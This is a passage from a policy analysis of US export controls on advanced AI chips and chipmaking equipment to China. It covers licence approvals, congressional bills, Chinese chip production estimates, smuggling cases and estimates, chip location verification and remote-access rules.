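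Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the approval figures on 19 November 2026, using a power in the 2018 act. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved about a quarter of them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says that some of Nvidia's applications relied on possible fronts for smugglers. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), the records mark the approved entries "Approved, not shipped".

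If all 879,868 approved chips were H200s, their combined TPP would be about 14 billion. That is nearly 18 times the amount the Diffusion Rule would have let a country in its middle group buy over three years under ordinary licences.

Beijing's import limits kept most of the chips out. Chinese officials reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers for training, and total approvals might be fewer than 200,000. The first import licences followed in August. The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Many of the chips are in Hong Kong, possibly because it meets that condition and American export rules treat it as part of China.

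| Measure | H200s or comparable chips |
|---|---|
| Requested from BIS, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Approved by BIS in the same period | 879,868 |
| Likely maximum under Beijing's approvals, as reported in July | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Reportedly stored in Hong Kong in November | About 600,000 |
| Reportedly obtained by several large internet companies | About 10,000 each |
| Sold by Nvidia in the quarter to 25 October | $2.4 billion worth |

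Nvidia does not publish the H200's price, but at $25,000 to $35,000 a chip, sales of $2.4 billion would amount to roughly 70,000 to 95,000 chips. That is broadly consistent with deliveries of 10,000 each to several companies. The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because they would be worth $15–21 billion at those prices. Nvidia may not have counted them as sold, or the two unnamed people who gave Reuters the number that AsiaOne repeated may have been wrong. Either way, probably around 100,000 or fewer H200s are in use on the mainland, excluding smuggled chips.

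Chinese companies clearly wanted more. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking over 6 million yuan (more than $800,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Beijing therefore chose the shortage, and its position is somewhat contradictory. Since 2020, China's competition regulator has required Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors, and in September 2025 it announced that the company had broken the terms. American controls and Chinese import limits now both prevent Nvidia from meeting such terms in full.

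On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason (Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). Beijing's limits are the simplest explanation, since any more chips would probably sit in a warehouse in Hong Kong. Nvidia's business in China had also become politically awkward, and Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before. The American rule has not changed, so Nvidia could resume sales if both governments allowed it.

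### Bills in Congress

Many members of Congress want to decide these questions by law. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to fill American orders before selling to China and other adversaries, and barred them from offering foreign buyers better prices (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). Microsoft, a large buyer of chips, supported it, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final version after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, according to Lawfare. The January 2026 rule includes a weaker form of the act's main idea, requiring exporters to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders. BIS can remove that requirement at any time, whereas only Congress could have repealed the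 act.

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, less than two weeks after Trump's decision on the H200. According to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025), his draft covered every chip at least as capable as the H20 and would have given Congress notice of sales to adversaries, as it gets for major arms sales. In January 2026, his committee voted 42 to 2 for a version that would require the administration to send Congress a certification 30 days before BIS grants a licence. The bill had a prominent opponent in the White House (Roll Call, 2026).

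In July Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year. His office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) describes the act as writing Trump's own restrictions on the most advanced chips into law, which may make it easier for the president to sign. Senators also planned to include the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act, on tracing where chips go, according to a news report that Banks's office republished. The text that House and Senate negotiators released on 8 December contains all three acts, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The AI OVERWATCH Act has therefore got further than the GAIN AI Act, which negotiators dropped at this stage a year earlier, but both chambers still have to pass the final bill.

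Notifying Congress may not stop many sales. Congress can pass a resolution against an arms sale, but the president can veto it, and no such resolution has ever blocked a sale. The bill would do more to end secrecy, because members of Congress would learn of a proposed sale to a company such as Tencent a month before BIS approved it. The public learned of the 2026 approvals about six months after the last one, and only because Mast chose to release the records.

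## Controls on chipmaking equipment and China's own production

Controls on chipmaking equipment limit China's ability to produce its own chips, and they act more slowly than controls on chip sales. A company that can't buy accelerators runs short within months, but a chipmaker that can't buy new machines still has its old ones, and may have stocked up before the ban. The ban constrains it when it tries to expand or move to a finer process.

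The effect of equipment controls also takes longer to undo than that of chip controls. Nvidia could resume H200 shipments within weeks if both governments agreed. If the Dutch government allowed EUV exports to China now, SMIC would still have to order the machines, install them and learn to use them. SMIC would reach high-volume production in the early 2030s, based on C.C. Wei's estimate that a new process takes five to seven years.

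Equipment controls also depend more on allies than chip controls do. An advanced chip factory needs American, Dutch and Japanese machines, and for etching or deposition a Japanese machine can often replace an American one. If only American companies stop selling, their competitors take the orders.

### American, Dutch and Japanese rules

In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for equipment going to Chinese factories that make advanced memory chips or logic chips of roughly 14 nanometres and below. It also barred Americans from helping those factories without a licence. In July 2023 Japan began requiring licences to export 23 kinds of equipment. The Netherlands had already kept EUV machines out of China, and in September 2023 it restricted the more precise types of DUV machine. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment in December 2024,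 it exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands because those countries had their own controls.

Dutch and Japanese export controls are looser than the American ones. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes servicing as the major gap. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may not service machines in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may, including models they can no longer sell there. Both keep full-time staff at the factories to calibrate machines and replace worn parts.

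Some experts told ChinaTalk that without this help the machines would stop working within a year. ChinaTalk doubts this. Most of the service engineers are Chinese and could work for the factories directly. Parts would be harder to replace, especially the lasers in DUV machines, which come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese firm Gigaphoton. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might supply substitutes. Chinese etching and deposition machines could also take over some of the work, but China has no good replacement for a failed ASML machine.

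### The 2026 moves to close the gaps

In April 2026 the Commerce Department sent letters ordering Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA to stop selling equipment to several factories of Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry. FDD's *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026) explains that Hua Hong had reportedly learned to make 7-nanometre chips and might take over some of SMIC's work for Huawei. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* reports that Hua Hong was expected to make only several thousand wafers of these chips a month by the end of the year. The letters did not bind ASML or Tokyo Electron.

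Members of both parties in Congress proposed a broader solution the same month. The US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), as introduced, would give allies 150 days to match American controls, extendable once by 90 days. After that, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies' exports, claiming authority over any machine that contains controlled American content, however little, or a chip made using American technology.

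| Gap | What China can still get | What the bill as introduced would do |
|---|---|---|
| Older lithography | Less precise DUV machines | Bar all immersion DUV machines, the type that prints through water |
| Servicing | Help from ASML and Tokyo Electron | Bar it at advanced factories and all sites of five named firms, including SMIC, CXMT and Huawei |
| Parts and components | Supplies from allied companies | Bar them for the same sites and for Chinese toolmakers |
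| Memory stacking | Some Japanese etching machines | Bar tools that make the vertical wires in HBM |

The bill would exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China. ChinaTalk expects it to put equipment controls almost permanently outside a president's authority, but the House text would expire after five years.

The Dutch foreign ministry called such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, planned to lobby against the bill in Washington in the second week of December (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

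The version in the defence bill released on 8 December is softer. It would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can buy now, according to Chris McGuire, quoted in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

### SMIC's best process

SMIC makes its most advanced chips with DUV machines on a process called N+3. In Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, made on this process, the finest metal lines repeat every 32.5 nanometres, compared with 36 nanometres in Intel's latest laptop chips. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) calls that comparison true but cherry-picked, because N+3 overall is only about as dense as TSMC's 6-nanometre process, which dates from 2020. Lines that repeat every 32.5 nanometres are about 16 nanometres wide. A DUV machine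 has a limit of 43 nanometres, and splitting the pattern in two would reduce that only to about 21, so SMIC has to divide these layers further, at extra cost.

Epoch AI estimates that N+3 fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half as many as TSMC's current 3-nanometre process, and expects TSMC to keep that twofold lead through 2030. A teardown of the Kirin 9030 found it much less power-efficient than foreign rivals (Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*).

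Estimates of how many advanced wafers China makes differ widely. Nikkei reported in February 2026 that the country produced fewer than 20,000, apparently per month, and aimed to reach 100,000 within one to two years. Some of Nikkei's sources spoke of adding another 500,000 by 2030, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis had forecast that SMIC alone would have capacity for 45,000 a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Part of the difference may be that Nikkei's figure is for output and SemiAnalysis's is for capacity.

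### From wafers to finished AI chips

Suppose SMIC devotes 10,000 wafers a month, half of Nikkei's upper figure, to Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950. The chip contains two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres each.

SMIC does not publish its yield. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work. In the simple yield model, e^(−A × D), where A is die area and D is defect density, that implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre, so 35% of the larger Ascend dies would work.

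| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a year | 120,000 | Assumed: 10,000 a month |
| Dies on each wafer | 143 | Calculated from Epoch AI's estimate of die size |
| Working dies per wafer | 50 | Calculated from the assumed 70% phone-chip yield |
| Pairs of working dies per wafer | 25 | Two dies per chip |
| Finished chips per wafer | 20 | Epoch AI's assumed 80% success rate in packaging |
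| Finished chips a year | 2.4 million | Calculated |

The result depends heavily on the number of defects. The same wafers would yield 4.1 million chips with half as many defects and 0.9 million with twice as many. Die size matters just as much. If Huawei used a single 800-square-millimetre die instead of two smaller ones, only 12% of the dies would work and each wafer would yield six or seven chips. This probably explains why Huawei gave the Ascend 950 smaller dies than its predecessor, the 910C, even though smaller dies limit the chip's speed. The 950 does about half as many calculations a second as an H100.

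The example also helps settle whether processors or memory limit Chinese production. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) identifies SMIC's factories as the immediate constraint, while Epoch AI names high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.1 million Ascend 950s in 2026. At 20 chips a wafer, that takes only 4,500 wafers a month, so Huawei should have enough. But its phones use the same process. Making 30 million phone processors a year, a guess based on sales in the tens of millions, would take nearly 8,000 more wafers a month. That would leave little of Nikkei's figure of 20,000 wafers a month for the other designers. Both accounts can therefore be right, because Huawei would be short mainly of memory while its smaller rivals would be short of wafers too.

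### Huawei's production and its memory problem

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave Congress a figure of 200,000 for 2025. He may have been counting only what Chinese factories could make. Huawei had also obtained more than 2 million dies from TSMC through a shell company, according to AI Frontiers.

Huawei also drew on a Chinese stockpile of about 13 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), most bought before the American ban of December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that few of Huawei's chips in 2026 use Chinese HBM.

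| Ascend model | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory that Chinese firms can supply | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The smuggling figures are speculative because Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue. The wafers in the worked example could make ten times as many processors as Chinese HBM could equip. The 950PR avoids the shortage, but its memory delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT, so it is better suited to processing documents than to generating answers.

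Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December Huawei asked prospective customers to supply their own HBM for its next chip, the Ascend 960DT. In September it had brought the chip's launch forward to early 2027 but cut the largest planned system from 15,488 chips to 4,096. Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, admitted that the company could not meet demand even within China (SETN, *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市*, 2026).

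CXMT is expanding quickly from a small base. SemiAnalysis figures used by Epoch AI put its HBM wafer starts at 5,000 a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Its technology is about two generations behind. Huawei is designing its own memory with a connection twice as wide as that of HBM4, the current standard. A research paper on the design is due in February, but mass production is still far off.

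### The EUV prototype and stacked processors

Former ASML engineers built China's reported EUV prototype in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, according to CSIS. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. A factory needs a machine that prints thousands of wafers a day for years with few faults. China can copy some of ASML's work, but making mirrors as good as Zeiss's remains a major obstacle. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV machines in production before 2030.

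Huawei is also trying to fit more transistors on a chip by stacking one layer of circuits on another, which it calls LogicFolding. It has begun with phone processors and plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030. Export controls don't cover most of the machines that join the layers. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Stacking is harder for AI chips than for phone processors, because both layers must work and large AI dies have far more defects and give off much more heat.

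### Rules that reserve a share for Chinese suppliers

According to Bresnick, Beijing has told chip factories to buy half their tools from Chinese manufacturers, and it has a similar rule for chips in data centres. It has also reportedly ordered telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. These rules give Chinese suppliers customers who would otherwise have bought better foreign products, and those customers' complaints help the suppliers improve.

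The drawback is lower output in the meantime. In the worked example, if Chinese tools caused 50% more defects, production would fall from 2.4 million chips a year to 1.4 million. Factories can limit this loss by using Chinese machines for less demanding steps or older kinds of chips.

Chinese companies held 10–15% of the country's chipmaking equipment market before the controls. Their share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, above the official target of 30%.

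### Did the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

CSIS argues that the controls mainly sped up China's switch to its own equipment and products. For decades Beijing had urged companies to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results. It wanted domestic production to cover 70% of demand by 2025, but production reached only about 30%. The controls made companies fear being cut off, which gave them their own reason to switch.

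AI Frontiers argues that the controls kept SMIC from becoming a leading producer. If SMIC had received its first EUV machine in 2019, it would probably have bought many more, the Chinese state would have invested heavily, and the company would now be second only to TSMC in advanced AI chips. Western companies would have expected lower profits and invested less.

CSIS assumes that without controls, Chinese factories would have gone on preferring foreign tools. AI Frontiers assumes that ASML would have kept delivering and that SMIC would have used its machines better than Samsung and Intel have. That is a strong assumption about SMIC, because Samsung and Intel have had EUV for years and still trail TSMC. SMIC could have become a much larger producer without reaching second place.

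But both claims can be true, because a country can replace more of its foreign tools and still make fewer advanced chips than it would have made with them. Ordinary chips offer a rough comparison, since the controls mostly did not cover them. Between 2014 and 2025, China's capacity to make ordinary chips grew four times as fast as world demand, and it now has about half the world's capacity. Most of the equipment it used was foreign. This suggests that Chinese chipmakers expand quickly when they have state money and good machines, which supports AI Frontiers on the direction of the controls' effect.

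CSIS has better evidence on tools, because Chinese toolmakers' market share grew rapidly after the controls began. But Beijing's investment drive dates from 2014, so some of that growth would have happened anyway, and most of it was probably in equipment for older processes. The controls have most likely reduced China's output of advanced chips so far while shortening the time it will need foreign tools, though nobody has measured the size of either effect.

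Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told Xi Jinping in 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. Martijn Rasser told The Cipher Brief that the target might be possible for older chips and packaging but was not credible for the most advanced chips.

If Bresnick is right that Beijing pursues self-sufficiency whatever Washington does, tighter controls would not necessarily repeat the effect CSIS describes. Chinese industry observers quoted in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) agree that the switch to domestic chips will continue whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. But ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales would make Chinese rivals develop their tools faster. He has a commercial interest in opposing such limits,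 but his argument is strongest for lithography, where Chinese factories still depend on ASML and have had the least reason to accept a poor domestic machine.

### What domestic chips mean for the PLA

The PLA has good reasons to choose a Chinese chip even if it is slower, because Washington cannot block deliveries and the PLA need not trust an American company about what the chip contains. FDD describes SMIC, CXMT and the flash-memory maker YMTC as important military suppliers, whose products go into weapons and into supercomputers for designing nuclear warheads. However, the PLA still seeks American chips.

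Slower chips are a small handicap for a headquarters. Reading 10 million tokens an hour takes 1.3 H100s. At half the H100's speed and the same utilisation, the same work takes 2.6 Ascend 950s, so a headquarters would need three, or perhaps four because Huawei's software is less mature. The 950DT could be slightly faster than the H100 at writing answers because it has faster memory. A force of three million using reasoning models might need 5,000 H100s. That is equivalent to about 10,000 Ascends, which is less than 1% of Huawei's production in 2026, and the state can give the PLA priority for them.

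Equipment controls therefore can't do much to stop the PLA from running AI models, but they can do more to hold it back by limiting the civilian companies that train those models. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, couldn't finish even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. However, Zhipu, another Chinese developer, has since released a model trained on domestic chips.

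Chinese-branded chips can also contain foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Newer models rely more on SMIC, which would help China in a war over Taiwan because SMIC's factories could keep running after TSMC's had stopped. But ASML and Tokyo Electron would probably withdraw their support, and SMIC would then have to maintain its foreign machines with stored parts and Chinese substitutes.

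## How restricted computing power still reaches China

Chinese companies that cannot get enough chips from Huawei, or from Nvidia under licence, can use American chips in two other ways. They can buy chips diverted from a lawful buyer to one barred from having them, or they can rent chips in a data centre abroad. Diversion breaks American law, but renting was mostly lawful until 19 November 2026.

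### How chips leave the lawful trade

Diversion usually begins with a sale that looks ordinary. A company in a country that is allowed to receive the chips orders servers and declares that it will use them itself. Brokers then send the servers on to China, often through another country and with false paperwork. The manufacturer may know nothing about it, or some of its staff may be helping. Once the chips are in China, sellers can trade them fairly openly, because Chinese law doesn't forbid trade in chips that are under US export controls.

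*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a paper from April 2026, explains why this is hard to stop. It argues that the controls assume someone can check who uses a chip after the sale, detect shipments through third countries and keep restricted customers from getting the same computing power another way. The controls provide no means of doing any of this.

Some diverted chips appear in public records. C4ADS (2026), a Washington organisation that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of much larger contracts. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS counted only chips named in the records, so its figures are evidence that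 these routes exist but a poor guide to how many chips pass through them.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Researchers have tried to estimate how many controlled chips reach China from what sellers offer there and from what goes missing elsewhere. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per listing for servers and 400 per listing for separate cards. Together, the listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate their stock, and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

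Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates. For the first, Epoch AI added up the diverted or missing chips alleged in indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer B200 counts as more than two.) It then lowered the figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling.

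The result depends mostly on the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which Epoch AI estimates at 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%. If 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China and investigators detected 25% of smuggling, the total would be 520,000. It would be 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10% and about 160,000 at 80%. The median comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not closely resemble chip smuggling.

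Epoch AI's other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling from about 200 to 12,000 chips, and adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without using a reseller.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
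| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diversion | To end of 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale | To end of 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The estimates agree fairly well, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its resale method from CNAS. The list of alleged diversions is the only largely separate evidence, and two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of it.

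A gap in customs records may be another sign of smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $31,000 per chip, the price implied by the Supermicro case, the difference would pay for some 100,000 chips. But the gap could have other causes. Two countries' trade figures rarely match, partly because they treat goods that pass through a third port differently.

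Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. At the top of its range, the share is more than half, while at the bottom, smuggling would be a useful supplement that investigators mostly know about already. Smuggling increased in 2025, partly because Washington had stopped sales of the H20, but American investigators have since disrupted several large operations, so it is unclear whether the trade is still growing.

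### The main prosecutions

The Justice Department has brought several cases since August 2025, and the amounts have become much larger.

| Announced | Accused | What prosecutors allege |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Two Chinese nationals in California | Exports of Nvidia chips through Singapore and Malaysia from October 2022 to July 2025 |
| November 2025 | Four people who used a Florida company, Janford Realtor | Diversion of 400 A100s |
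| December 2025 | Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner | Diversion of 1,776 H100s, by Epoch AI's count; both pleaded guilty |
| March 2026 | Three people connected with Supermicro | A scheme involving $2.5 billion of servers, of which at least $510 million worth went to China in about three weeks |
| October 2026 | The owner of EarthMade Computer in California | Smuggling of more than $300 million of servers through Malaysia and Singapore |

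The March case is by far the largest. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* does not name the manufacturer, which Epoch AI identifies as Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors charged one of its co-founders, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker, but not the company. They allege that a firm in Southeast Asia ordered the servers as if for its own use, had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

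The manufacturer audited the buyer in August 2025, and the Commerce Department later carried out its own inspection. The accused allegedly prepared for these visits by filling a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers. Surveillance cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the dummies. The defendants are presumed innocent, but if the allegations are true, an inspector can't establish where the chips are by counting boxes and reading labels.

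In the October case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) reports an indictment on three counts. Prosecutors say EarthMade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia between January and October 2024 (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026). The arrest came about two years after those payments. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper on tracking chips, notes that investigators in such cases work from shipping and payment records, months or years after the event. Prosecution may deter future smugglers, but by then the chips are in use and authorities are unlikely to recover them.

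### The allegations against Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, has become the most disputed case. It began as the foreign arm of a Chinese video-game developer and took its present name in March 2023, when all its shares passed to Huang Le Limited, a company in the British Virgin Islands. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. By November 2023 an entity owned by a Singaporean businessman held her shares. ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025, company conducts probe over Nvidia* (2026) reports that Megaspeed's total assets grew about 90-fold in 2024, to almost $3 billion.

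The suspicion that Megaspeed's chips went to China rests mainly on a difference between two counts. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, at a cost of at least $4.6 billion, whereas Nvidia's staff found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 or so could be in China, at sites Nvidia did not visit, or with another buyer in the region. Epoch AI counts them in its total of alleged diversions, but its model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

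Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said there was "no evidence" of illicit transfers and that BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Nvidia considers the claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked". Megaspeed has since hired outside lawyers to conduct an internal investigation.

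The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's confidence, unless the company was only being cautious. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation but has not announced charges. Singapore questioned Alice Huang, whom it suspected of playing down her role in Megaspeed, and held her passport for a time, but found insufficient evidence of a crime.

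The case reached Nvidia's leadership in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive after scrutiny of his relationship with Alice Huang (no relation). The New York Times had reported that American officials believed she was working for Beijing. The attorney general said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about that, and Beijing rejects the allegation. These events do not establish where the 50,000 processors are.

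Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Until November 2026 that business could be lawful, so evidence that it had Chinese customers does not show that it smuggled anything.

### BIS's staff and budget

BIS has few people to check any of this. Its roughly 600 employees cover everything from machine tools to pathogens, as well as chips. Its budget was about $191 million in the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, and Congress raised it to $235 million for 2026, which is less than a tenth of the alleged cost of the servers in the Supermicro case.

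The shortage of export control officers is worst where chips are being diverted. In 2023 Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, who later wrote the CNAS estimate, noted that BIS had one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. More officers would help, but they need the host government's consent to inspect a site, and the use of dummy servers suggests that they also need a better way to identify chips.

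### Chips that report their location

One proposed remedy is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. It would require a way to verify the location of controlled chips, and exporters would have to tell BIS if a chip turned up somewhere it was not allowed to be. A House committee passed the act in March 2026, and it is now part of the defence bill.

The simplest method measures how long a message takes. A trusted server, the landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip sets an upper limit on the distance:

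greatest distance (km) = 200 × round-trip time (ms) ÷ 2

If a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres. That range includes the data centres of southern Malaysia but no part of China. A chip in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can delay the reply but not speed it up, so a chip in Shanghai cannot pass as one in Malaysia unless someone extracts its key.

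The method has several technical weaknesses. A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip has moved, because congested networks also cause delays. Landmarks need to be close to the chips and controlled by someone trustworthy. In northern Vietnam, a few milliseconds of uncertainty could make it unclear which side of the Chinese border a chip is on. The most serious problem is that a chip may not reply at all, either because a smuggler has disconnected it from the internet or because an honest bank or defence ministry keeps its systems isolated. BIS could visit sites where chips don't reply, but it is short of inspectors. Alternatively, chips could stop working unless they regularly received permission, as in schemes such as *5G CATS*, which would use mobile networks for authorisation. That would be much harder to evade, but it would also let whoever grants permission turn off a customer's computers.

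Nvidia opposes any such switch, arguing that hackers could use it too. In 2025 its chief security officer wrote that its chips have no back doors or kill switches and should not have any. Sales could also suffer if foreign customers do not trust a chip that sends information to the United States. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 could be tracked or disabled, citing American lawmakers' calls for such features. Huawei would presumably raise the same concern with buyers in other countries.

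These objections are stronger against remote shutdown than against location checks, which do not reveal what the customer is computing. Nvidia has built location software that customers can choose to install, according to a December 2025 Reuters report cited in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). A voluntary scheme will not catch a buyer who plans to resell the chips, but it shows that checking location is practical on at least some existing hardware. The software would be more useful if exporters made it a condition of sale.

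### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can rent American chips abroad instead of importing them. In March 2025, engineers flew from China to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained AI models on servers with Nvidia chips and planned to take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025). Malaysia said it was looking into the report. Most customers would not need to fly, since they can send data over a network.

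American export rules barely covered remote access to chips because they regulate the movement of goods, software and technology. BIS said in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations. As the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a data centre could therefore let a customer remotely use a chip that it could not lawfully have shipped to them. In May 2025, however, BIS warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a data centre would train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A civilian developer could still rent computing power, even if the PLA might later adopt its models.

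Under the Commerce Department's 2026 guidance, foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence to buy restricted chips, just as their parents do. But a Shanghai company's subsidiary in Malaysia could rent the same chips from a Malaysian or American cloud company there without a licence.

Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, had separately introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The House passed it, but the administration acted before Congress as a whole did.

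### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on the day it was published, and the bureau invited public comments afterwards. Following a presidential order, it uses "Super Intelligence" wherever earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence". The new term still means ordinary AI, not machines that surpass humans.

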